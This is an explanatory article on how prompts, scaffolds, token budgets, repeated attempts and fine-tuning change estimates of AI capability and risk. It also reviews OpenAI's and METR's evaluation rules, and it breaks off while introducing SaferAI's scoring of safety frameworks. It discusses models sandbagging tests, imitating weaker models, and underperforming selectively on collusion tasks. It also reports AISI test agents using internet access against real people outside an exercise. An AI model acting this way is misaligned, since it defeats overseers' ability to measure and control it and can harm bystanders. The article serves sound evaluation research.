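# How elicitation methods and compute budgets shape estimates of AI capability and risk

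## What a capability estimate measures and which choices enter it

A capability estimate is a figure for what an AI model can do, usually a score on a set of tasks. Developers, governments and outside researchers rely on these estimates to judge how useful or dangerous a model is. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body for advanced AI, estimated how long the computer-security tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 2 hours when each attempt was capped at 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), and about 14 hours when the cap was 50 million.

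*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for policymakers, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Testers set those conditions. Elicitation covers the methods they use to get a model to show what it can do, such as prompting, tools, repeated attempts and retraining. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and the performance that better elicitation would have reached. A single test cannot show how large the gap is; its size becomes known when someone gets better performance from the same model. Developers report their results in a system card (or model report), which describes a model's tests and safeguards.

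### One test from start to finish

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes its procedure in enough detail to follow a single run. The researchers, most of them at AISI, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. One of their benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, was TerminalBench, in which a model must complete tasks on a computer by typing commands.

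The tester first has to choose a specific version of a model, since one product name can cover several. AISI tested two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that an attacker must cross step by step. Many models also have a setting for how long they reason before each step, which the team set high. Safeguards against harmful use, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, can also affect the result, because a model that refuses a task fails it even if it could have done it. In its guidelines for testers, METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, classed such refusals as "spurious" failures because a small amount of further training would probably remove them.

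The prompt is the model's written instructions. It can state only the task, or it can also encourage the model to plan and to split the task into parts, as AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* suggests. McFadyen and colleagues followed every submitted answer with a message inviting the model to refine its work or try something substantially different.

The next choice was which tools to give the model. For TerminalBench it had a command line and the programming language Python, while for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it could only submit answers. Testers who want to know what an attacker could do may give the model an attacker's tools. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber test, and in a small number of runs they used it to act against real people outside the exercise. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and, according to its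 *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), tightened internet access before resuming most of its work. Such restrictions make a test safer but somewhat less like the attack it is meant to represent.

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that runs the model's commands, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step. A model that pursues a goal through this loop with little human oversight is called an agent. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout. Each model could take in only a limited amount of text at once, with the smallest limit being 200,000 tokens. Whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary the model had written. Otherwise a run would have to end when it reached the model's limit.

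The scaffold also affects how many tokens a model uses. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested a scaffold that made Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stop and report a difficulty. With this scaffold, the agent used more tokens than the unmodified version in every comparison on two game-like benchmarks. Some of the scaffold's gain may therefore come from the extra tokens. The paper does not establish this, and better performance may also increase token use, since an agent that reaches later levels of a game has more left to play.

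Every run had a token budget, a cap on the text the model could read and write in one attempt. For TerminalBench the cap was 10 million tokens, counting input, output and reasoning. Testers use the budget as a measure of inference compute (or test-time compute), the computation a model uses while working on a task. A run stops when its tokens run out, and it counts as a failure if the model has not yet submitted a correct answer. This happened in 13% of the TerminalBench runs with feedback. Instead of giving one score, a tester can plot performance against the budget. If this capability curve is still climbing at the cap, the final score is only a lower bound. Long curves require large budgets, and some evaluations of leading models now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026).

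The tokens can go into one long run, in which the model explores and corrects its mistakes (serial compute), or into several shorter runs that each start afresh (parallel compute). The TerminalBench test used both. Within a run, the model could submit up to 999 answers, but a second model ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row. Each task got five separate runs under each of two feedback conditions. In the oracle feedback condition, the model learned after every submission whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first success. In the other condition, it received a neutral acknowledgement and had to judge for itself whether it had finished.

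Someone then has to decide what counts as success. TerminalBench comes with unit tests, programs that check the result, and McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions passed. An ordinary user has no such program to pick out the good answer, so the team also scored the runs without feedback by the first or last submission alone. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. Solve rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks.

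The result is a percentage that is hard to interpret outside the benchmark, so testers add a human baseline. For each task in its 2024 suite, METR estimated how long a person with the relevant expertise would need, using real attempts where it had them. The time horizon builds on such estimates. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. AISI's figures of 2 and 14 hours are 80% horizons. The token budget strongly affects this measure because longer tasks take more tokens. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens and one that takes an hour needs millions, so a low cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

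The last choice is the capability threshold with which a developer compares the result. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, and a capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger ones. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. When a threshold describes a harm in words, a test score alone can't establish whether a model has reached it, so a developer may turn to expert judgement, meaning numbers or verdicts obtained by asking people.

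### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Suppose that a model solves a certain task in a fraction p of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which testers write as pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts therefore has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

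The formula holds for one task, but an average over many tasks need not follow it. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in a benchmark, ten attempts raise its average from 10% to 65%, but if it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, the average stays at 10%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined mathematics problems and attempts to break models' safeguards. On each problem, the chance that all k attempts would fail shrank exponentially with k, as the formula predicts, but in most cases a small share of problems with tiny chances of success made the average improve much more slowly.

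Putting a measured success rate p into the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives a result that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. The measured rate is noisy, and because the formula's curve flattens as p rises, overestimates of p raise the result less than underestimates lower it. A tester can avoid this bias by running n attempts, where n is at least k, counting the c successes, and computing the chance that a random draw of k attempts from the n contains a success. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With one success in ten attempts, pass@5 is 50% by this method and 41% by the first formula.

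Pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) separates coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, from precision, the ability to identify that attempt. For software, unit tests can be used to identify it. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real reports of software problems, an open model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The mathematics word problems in the same study had no automatic checker. A small model's coverage of these problems rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000, but the accuracy of its final answers, which the team selected by majority vote or with a scoring model, rose at best from 40.50% to 41.41%. Reporting only the 98.44% would mislead anyone who had to act on a single answer.

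Later work has not closed this gap in general. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found substantial differences between pass@16 and what voting or a trained selector recovered, though it used small open models. Checkers also make errors and tend to repeat them when rerun, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accounts for both problems in a method for dividing compute between attempts and checks. In a small pilot with stronger models, however, McFadyen and colleagues report that a language model choosing among the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

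The figure also applies outside the test only if failed attempts have no consequences. For example, an intruder who sets off an alarm on the third failed attempt does not get to make a tenth.

### What the tester wants to know

In the earlier example, the model succeeds on 10% of tries, so someone who asks it once has a 10% chance of a good result. An attacker who can make ten tries and check the answers has about a 65% chance of getting at least one. The model's maximum is higher still, and reaching it might take a better scaffold, retraining or a thousand tries. Performance in ordinary use, performance within a given attacker's reach and the model's maximum are different quantities, so a score that estimates one well can estimate another badly.

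To measure what a model can do in ordinary use, a tester wants the version customers get, with its safeguards on and the tools and budget customers have. A score that credits the best of many submissions overstates capability in ordinary use. Testing the customer version may greatly underestimate what an attacker could do after stealing the model and training away its refusals.

Estimating what an attacker could do with a model requires assumptions about the attacker. According to AISI, malicious users differ in their technical skill at elicitation, their access to computation, and whether they know the subject well enough to write good prompts and assess the output. McFadyen and colleagues write that the upper end of the capability curve is relevant to well-resourced actors, and the lower end to misuse by people with little to spend. A single score at a middling budget may not describe what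 either group could do.

No finite test can reach the maximum, so METR's 2024 guidelines aimed to estimate the capabilities that are likely to be accessible with a plausible amount of enhancement after training. The tester gives the model basic fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples), good tools and a good scaffold, then sorts the remaining failures. The tester fixes spurious failures, such as refusals or a wrong token limit that stopped the run early, or counts them as successes. The tester tries to fix real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, using a separate set of practice tasks, and counts those that persist as failures. Some failures fall in between because a remedy that helps on one task may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens. METR warned that wrongly treating a failure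 as spurious inflates the estimate, while missing a curable weakness lowers it. It described its recommendations as informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods and applied them in the same way to every model, which makes the models easier to compare. They present their scores as a conservative lower bound on what more compute can elicit. The scores do not estimate the maximum or correspond to any particular attacker.

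A low score may also reflect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test by the model or by those who run it. One of METR's reasons for active elicitation was that an outside tester may worry that somebody has adjusted a model to fail the specific tasks in the test while leaving most of its underlying ability intact. This is harder to sustain when the tester works to improve the model's performance.

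### Where computation enters

Training compute is the computation used to make a model. Most of it goes into pre-training, when the model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Researchers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations. This computation is complete before a test begins, but testers need more training compute if they fine-tune the model for the test, to remove refusals or improve its use of tools. Inference compute is the computation the model uses to work on the test's tasks, and testers usually count it in tokens.

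The effect of elicitation on performance is sometimes expressed as an equivalent increase in training compute. AISI, for example, cites research that likens the performance gains from elicitation techniques to those from five to twenty times more training compute. The techniques can require far less compute than that.

Most of the evidence on how compute changes capability estimates concerns inference compute. A tester can raise the token cap on any model it can query, whereas fine-tuning requires either a retraining service from the developer or access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Having less evidence on fine-tuning does not mean its effect is smaller. In 2024, METR thought it likely that testers could improve agents significantly more than it had, especially with access to the weights or a more flexible retraining service.

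## What theory says about underestimation and when a test bounds risk

A model that completes a task can do it under the conditions of the test. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it a poor prompt, too few tokens or the wrong tools. Test results therefore set a lower limit on a model's capability but no upper limit. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) illustrates this with cyber tests from that year. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a kind of memory error) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% of them in one attempt and 100% in several attempts.

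### What a failed test can show

If test conditions stay fixed, repeated failures put an upper limit on a model's success rate. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training changes models' reasoning, applies this rule to 128 attempts, for which the limit is about 2.3%.

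This limit applies only to the model with that prompt, scaffold and budget. Another 128 failures with the same bad prompt would halve it without showing how the model would perform with a better prompt. A single failure shows even less because, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out, it can result from an unstable output, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the model's answer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

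Researchers disagree about whether failure across a very large number of samples shows a limit on what a model could do after more training. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) suggests that such consistent failure means a problem is beyond the model's reasoning ability. It argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, can strengthen only solutions that the model already sometimes produces. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), however, pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model and neither predicts nor bounds performance after training. The second view is safer for estimating risk, because an attacker who can retrain a model is not restricted to reinforcement learning and could fine-tune it on worked examples, which can supply solutions that the model has never produced.

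A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability when the test was more likely to detect that ability. Suppose a tester puts the chance that a model has some dangerous ability at 50%, and a model without the ability always fails. If the test detects the ability 90% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to 9%. If the test detects it only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 41%.

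### Assumptions that turn a failure into evidence of safety

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out what a developer has to assume to argue that a model is safe because it failed tests of dangerous capabilities. In the usual procedure, as they describe it, testers identify ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do the proxies. If it can't, the developer infers that it is unlikely to have the dangerous capability. This inference requires three assumptions about the model being tested.

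One assumption is that the testers have considered every route to harm. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify this for misuse, if its testers can find every route that malicious people would find. That is difficult when the malicious people work for a well-resourced state. It is harder still when the harm would come from an AI system acting on its own, because the system may notice routes no human has thought of.

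The proxies must also be valid, meaning that a model that fails the proxy cannot succeed at the dangerous task. A correlation between the two is not enough. For example, a model that fails a test of writing malware from scratch could still help an attacker who already has malware and only needs to get into a network. Safety precautions, such as AISI's limits on internet access, can also weaken a proxy. Barnett and Thiergart think it may be possible to justify proxies as valid for misuse, given enough knowledge of the field. They do not see how to do so for autonomous systems, which may succeed in ways that don't require competence at the proxy.

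The third assumption is adequate elicitation. For misuse, the testers have to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as attackers would, and a developer can give them advantages, such as fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training. Those advantages disappear if attackers steal the weights, so Barnett and Thiergart make good security part of the argument. For an autonomous system, the testers would have to get close to the model's "true limit", because there is no attacker whose skill they could match instead. They could fall short because they don't know the best methods or because the model is sandbagging. Fine-tuning helps when humans can supply examples of the dangerous skill, which they can't do for attacks they haven't discovered.

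Predictions about future models need further assumptions. Developers hope to see precursor capabilities in time to stop or add safeguards. These are weaker skills expected to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart argue that precursors may not come first, and that better elicitation could raise both kinds of capability at once.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that regulators should require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, that outside experts should review the justifications, and that development should halt if they are inadequate. They also write that tests "do not provide strong evidence about the lack of capabilities". This seems too strong as a general claim. If testers with better skills and access than any likely attacker fine-tune a model on similar tasks and it still fails thousands of attempts, that is fairly strong evidence that those attackers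 would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept that such a test could work for misuse in principle, but doubt whether anyone had run one by 2024.

### A formal model of the shortfall

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model how far tests underestimate an AI system's dangerous capabilities. They place these capabilities on a single scale, where y is the system's true level. Tests for levels above y always fail. The estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which a test succeeds, so ŷ never exceeds y.

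How close it gets depends on the test sensitivity rate r(u), the rate at which the tests detect ability at level u. The estimate is at or below some level x if every test between x and y misses. The chance of this is

P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y.

If the rate is a constant k, the chance is e^(−k(y − x)). In other words, the chance that the shortfall exceeds an amount d is e^(−kd), for any d below y. The shortfall cannot exceed y, because the scale starts at zero. Its expected value is the integral of these chances over d from 0 to y:

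E[y − ŷ] = (1 − e^(−ky))/k

With k = 0.5, the expected shortfall is 0.79 for a model at level 1, 1.84 at level 5 and 1.99 at level 10. As y grows it approaches 1/k, which here is 2. If testers quadruple the sensitivity to k = 2, the limit falls to 0.5. (Bova and colleagues describe the bias as positive, but their formula, the expected estimate minus y, gives a negative number.)

The same reasoning gives the chance of failing to detect that a model has crossed a capability threshold. If the threshold is at level 5 and the model has reached level 10, only tests above level 5 can reveal the crossing. With k = 0.5, the probability that they all miss it is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. If sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because the testers lacked the resources to build harder tests, that probability rises to e^(−0.9), or about 41%. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold past the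 point where sensitivity drops, it exceeded 80%. A developer therefore needs good tests of capabilities beyond the threshold as well as up to it.

Better elicitation raises the sensitivity rate in this model, though not necessarily by the same amount at every level. For example, a low token budget reduces sensitivity most on long tasks. If more dangerous tasks are also longer, the reduction is largest at the highest levels, and the shortfall keeps growing as models improve instead of levelling off at 1/k.

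The derivation also assumes that failing the harder tests gives no information about the next easier one. In practice, a single cause, such as a model refusing every dangerous request or a tool that never worked, can produce a long run of failures that the formula treats as very unlikely. Shared causes make large shortfalls more common than a constant k suggests.

Bova and colleagues leave out overestimates, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. An estimate can exceed y because a model may have seen leaked answers in training or may cheat. Correct answers can mislead even without leaks or cheating. In *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for the root cause of a fault, between 15% and 23% of each model's correct answers lacked support in the evidence. The single scale is also a simplification, because the greatest risks may come from combinations of capabilities.

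The sensitivity rate is hard to measure. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer the rates from published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. Their paper uses illustrative levels and rates, so a reader cannot use the formula to correct a published score.

### Bounding attackers and bounding the model

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, presents a more optimistic view of whether elicitation can support an upper bound, at least for a particular deployment. It distinguishes two purposes of elicitation that use similar techniques but need different arguments.

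Human-bounding elicitation aims to bound what human attackers could do with a model by prompting it, building a scaffold for it or fine-tuning it. The developer hires a red team to play the attackers, and the bound holds if the team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Assessing the bound mostly means comparing the two groups' labour and skills. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model, and its members are probably more skilled.

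Generalization-bounding elicitation aims to bound how the model itself might behave in deployment, where new inputs might "unlock" dangerous behaviour that did not appear in the test. The developer uses prompting or fine-tuning to create a version that should be at least as dangerous as the deployed model could be. The size of the red team does not show whether this has worked. If the developer uses fine-tuning to address sandbagging, it has to argue that a model that underperforms on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks, and that training would then remove the behaviour.

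Either step can fail. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If collusion with other AI systems is one of the test tasks, a model might underperform on that task alone, and training on the five training tasks would not correct it. Training on human demonstrations may also miss a model's best strategies. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants, so a model that learned to copy the humans might do worse. Researchers can test parts of the argument on models they have deliberately trained to hide abilities.

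Theory suggests that behavioural tests can never completely settle what a model can do or how risky it is. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that no behavioural test can expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. Anyone who concludes from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model cooperated. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers situations that are rare in testing but common in use, a mismatch that can arise without any deception. For example, a self-driving car may meet little snow in its tests and then go to an owner who drives in snow on nearly every trip. If a situation makes up a share ε of randomly drawn test inputs, a tester needs ln(1/η)/ε inputs to meet it at least once with probability 1 − η. For a situation that makes up one input in 1,000, a 95% chance takes about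 3,000 inputs. These worst-case results don't establish how often real models imitate weaker ones or change their behaviour in deployment.

Both of Redwood's bounds can stop holding when conditions change. A red team that outperforms today's attackers may not match attackers who have next year's scaffolds and training methods. If the attackers are lone terrorists, the developer can repeat the exercise, because its red team can read the same new research they can. But a developer that has published the weights would have to bound everything the whole research community might invent, and it could not withdraw the model. The bound on the model's own behaviour holds only for a fixed model in a fixed environment. New tools, longer tasks or a better scaffold can give the model opportunities that the test did not include.

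Redwood Research proposes either forecasting the improvements or rerunning the tests as methods and conditions change. Rerunning the tests protects people only while the developer keeps the model secure on its own servers and can still respond to a bad result.

### What a score is an estimate of

The arguments so far treat capability as a quantity that a test can underestimate. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score is not evidence of capability until the tester states what capability means. They take their alternatives from psychometrics, the study of how to measure human abilities.

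In classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus random error:

φ = θ + ε

The errors average to zero and do not depend on ability, so the estimate of capability is simply average accuracy. Nearly all AI benchmarks report this figure. In item response theory, ability is a hidden quantity that determines the chance of answering each question correctly:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(aθ − b)))

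Here b is the question's difficulty and a is how strongly the answer depends on ability. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. Two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they miss different questions.

Both theories treat errors as random, but rewording a question can shift an AI model's performance systematically. Jo and Wilson therefore add a wording term to each theory and assume that the effects of wording average to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. A benchmark usually contains only one wording of each question, often written by the same people, so its average score can include a bias that adding more questions in the same style will not remove.

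They tested this on seven small open models and eight tasks, with 20 variants of each question. Average accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the original wording and the variants, and which was higher depended on the model and the task. Some rankings reversed, as when a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one on the original wording of questions about causation but lost to it on the variants. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI models from 2025, the differences were generally smaller, at roughly 0 to 8 points on one of the two tasks. It is unclear how large the differences are for current leading models.

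When Jo and Wilson applied both theories to the variants, the model rankings mostly agreed. Item response theory sometimes distinguished models that average accuracy could not, and it needed fewer questions to do so. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. The choice of theory made a moderate difference in this experiment, smaller than the large differences that wording could cause.

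Prompts, sampling settings and inference methods can also shift scores systematically, and the tester has to decide whether to average over them or hold them fixed. Averaging over wordings is suitable for estimating how a model performs for typical users, but it can understate what an attacker could achieve by trying 20 wordings and keeping the one that works best.

### Maximum or realistic conditions

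The main reason to estimate a model's maximum capability, rather than only its performance under ordinary conditions, is that attackers can choose the prompt, the scaffold and the number of attempts, and may need only one success. A model that completes a task once in 1,000 attempts will look incapable in most tests, yet 1,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Once one attacker finds a method that works, others can copy it. If the weights are public, testers also have to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet. The case for estimating the maximum is even stronger for autonomous systems, because the model might use abilities that no human has managed to elicit.

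The argument for testing under realistic conditions is that the best result reached with unlimited retries may not reflect how anyone uses the model. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when the number of attempts, k, is very large, flawed reasoning can produce correct answers by chance. On a question with four options, guessing has a 99% chance of at least one correct answer in 16 tries. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes a measure with an explicit reliability threshold, which changed the ranking of several training methods. Attackers also have limited budgets, and they may be unable to check answers or risk failed attempts. A developer that ignores these limits may withhold a useful model because of an attack that nobody could carry out.

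Jo and Wilson discuss a related view that a benchmark's main purpose is to predict real outcomes such as deployment failures and safety incidents. They agree that such predictions matter but want them alongside an explicit theory of capability. Predicting the number of incidents from a score based on unlimited retries also requires knowing how often people will make that many attempts.

An estimate of a model's maximum capability indicates whether anyone could get it to do a task at all, while an estimate under realistic conditions indicates how well and how often it will do the task for particular people with particular resources.

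Barnett and Thiergart accept the other side's point that, for misuse, testers need to consider only what humans can elicit, not the model's full potential. The two sides still disagree about which humans to consider, how much they can spend, and how many years of improvement in methods to allow for.

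## What developers' policies and reports say about their choices

Before testing a model, developers have to decide which attackers to allow for and how hard those attackers would try. They set general rules for this in their safety frameworks and describe what they did with a particular model in its system card. Readers can learn from these documents what a company promised and what it disclosed, but not necessarily whether the elicitation was good, because a tester can carry out a sensible rule badly and still describe the result accurately.

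### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In each area it defines a High capability threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which requires them even during development. OpenAI intends its tests to approximate the full capability that the attacker in its threat model (its account of who could cause the harm, and how) could get out of the AI. Testers therefore use the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the AI that very rarely refuses test requests on safety grounds. OpenAI notes that this may require a separate variant of the AI.

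OpenAI's rule on fine-tuning depends on how much access attackers are likely to have. OpenAI gives the example of fine-tuning a model for the tests if it plans to release the weights. The rule doesn't clearly require fine-tuning on the dangerous task for a model that stays on the company's servers. METR's 2024 guidelines call for at least basic fine-tuning in every case, partly because someone might steal the model. OpenAI deals with theft mainly through security controls, which it requires for models at the High level. If those controls failed, thieves could fine-tune the model, and OpenAI might never have measured what the fine-tuned version could do.

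OpenAI's evaluation rules don't specify a token budget, a number of attempts or an amount of money to spend. The highest setting may make a model reason for longer before each step, but a tester still has to choose when to stop the run. That choice can change the result several-fold, as AISI's estimates of 2 and 14 hours showed, so two testers could both follow OpenAI's rules and report very different figures.

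OpenAI allows for later improvements in elicitation but doesn't quantify them. It regards any one-time test as a lower bound on what people may get from the model in use, says it takes this uncertainty into account, and promises to reassess its evaluations "as needed" when techniques change. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, adds that OpenAI applies "appropriate safety margins". As an example, it says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

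In August 2026 OpenAI did this with Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. By the time it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September, it had run more evaluations and believed that the model met the threshold. The cautious first assessment agreed with the later one in this case, although OpenAI made both. The rule still leaves a lot to judgement, since people can disagree about how much testing it takes to rule something out.

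OpenAI's framework lists two possible responses to models that might be sandbagging. Testers can find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem, or they can use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. The framework also lists sandbagging as a research area, so these are plans for a problem that OpenAI was still studying. Testers would need to justify such a bound separately, as the previous section explained.

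The framework requires new tests when a deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. OpenAI's examples include:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- an agent, even one used only inside the company, that substantially extends what AI systems can do
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing the weights
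- a minor update or a smaller copy of a model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

None of these triggers is based on training compute or elapsed time. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does depend on compute thresholds, because the laws it addresses use them to define which models they cover. Neither kind of trigger deals directly with a model that stays the same while other people build better scaffolds for it. For that case, OpenAI relies on its promise to watch the field and reassess when necessary.

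These rules may soon change. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting the framework in August 2026. The September post on Astra links to OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 version, which suggests that this version still applied when the company first rated a model Critical.

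### METR's procedure

METR's 2024 guidelines have much the same aim as OpenAI's rule, but they set out a procedure that another team could check. Work on the practice tasks, known as the development set, ends when no spurious failures remain and the tester has dealt with every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, the tester need only deal with the five most important.

The tester then runs the real test set. Someone reads every run that scored below the maximum and records why the model failed. A third party can later check the transcripts to confirm that each failure the tester counted was real, or that the tester had made a proper attempt to fix it.

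METR also warns that a low success rate on easy tasks may mean the elicitation was poor. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test may mean the tester fitted the scaffold too closely to the practice tasks. If the total score falls significantly after researchers exclude or rerun some attempts, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. It also advises testers to try the whole procedure on a model whose abilities they know, to see whether it gives a reasonable score.

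In a companion protocol for testing how well models can act on their own, METR (2024) states that the compute budget for each task should be at least twice the cost of the human labour needed to do it. If a task would take $500 of an engineer's time, the model gets at least $1,000 of compute. Unlike a fixed token cap, this budget grows with the length of the task, and it buys more tokens as prices fall.

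The number of runs depends on how confident the developer needs to be. Suppose its safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold, but after one run of each task the 95% confidence interval still includes the threshold. The developer must then either repeat the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold, with a statistical correction for choosing when to stop based on the results, or treat the model as above the threshold. This resembles OpenAI's rule for cases it cannot rule out, except that METR defines in advance what ruling out means. The interval covers only random variation between runs, so it would not reveal a bad scaffold that lowered scores on every run.

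METR's protocol then combines the results into one figure. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a skilled person: 1 to 4 minutes at level 0, 4 to 16 minutes at level 1, and so on, with each level four times as long as the one before. The tester averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages to get a total, L. The score in hours is

H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none of the longer ones. L is then 3.34 and H is about 1.7 hours. Because L is an exponent, elicitation that adds to L multiplies H. If a better scaffold raised success at the fifth level from 10% to 60%, L would rise by 0.5 and H would double to about 3.4 hours. H is an early measure similar to the time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. H instead balances failures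 on short tasks against successes on long ones.

Before comparing the score with a threshold, the developer raises it by a safety margin to allow for whatever could happen after the decision. This includes fine-tuning by other people if the decision is to publish the weights, and the effect of extra training compute if the decision is to train a larger model (METR's example is a fourfold increase). METR published rough estimates of how much enhancement after training improves agents, which a developer could use to set the margin. It warned that these might be too high, because it may have chosen test tasks that happened to suit the best agents of the time. But METR also believed that testers could improve agents much further, which suggests the estimates might be too low.

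METR's researchers were not ready to recommend thresholds in general, but they offered one very conservative bound. They said a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold scale-up. This bound no longer helps much with leading models. AISI's figures of 2 and 14 hours are both above an hour, though they are based on a different measure and cover only computer security.

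At the end, the researchers sign declarations that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggests checking both claims later by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the forecast with what agents actually do. These checks could reveal poor elicitation that can't be detected from the wording of a developer's policy.

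METR designed the protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars, and had not yet used it for a full evaluation when it published the guidelines. A company that tests a new model every few weeks would have trouble reading every failed run. OpenAI cites frequent releases as a reason to run automated tests on every model but slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming, only on some. The choice is reasonable, but the most careful elicitation may then go only to models that the quick tests have flagged, and a quick test with weak elicitation could miss a model that needs a deep dive.

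### How firmly companies commit themselves

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They published each company's score on each criterion, with the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

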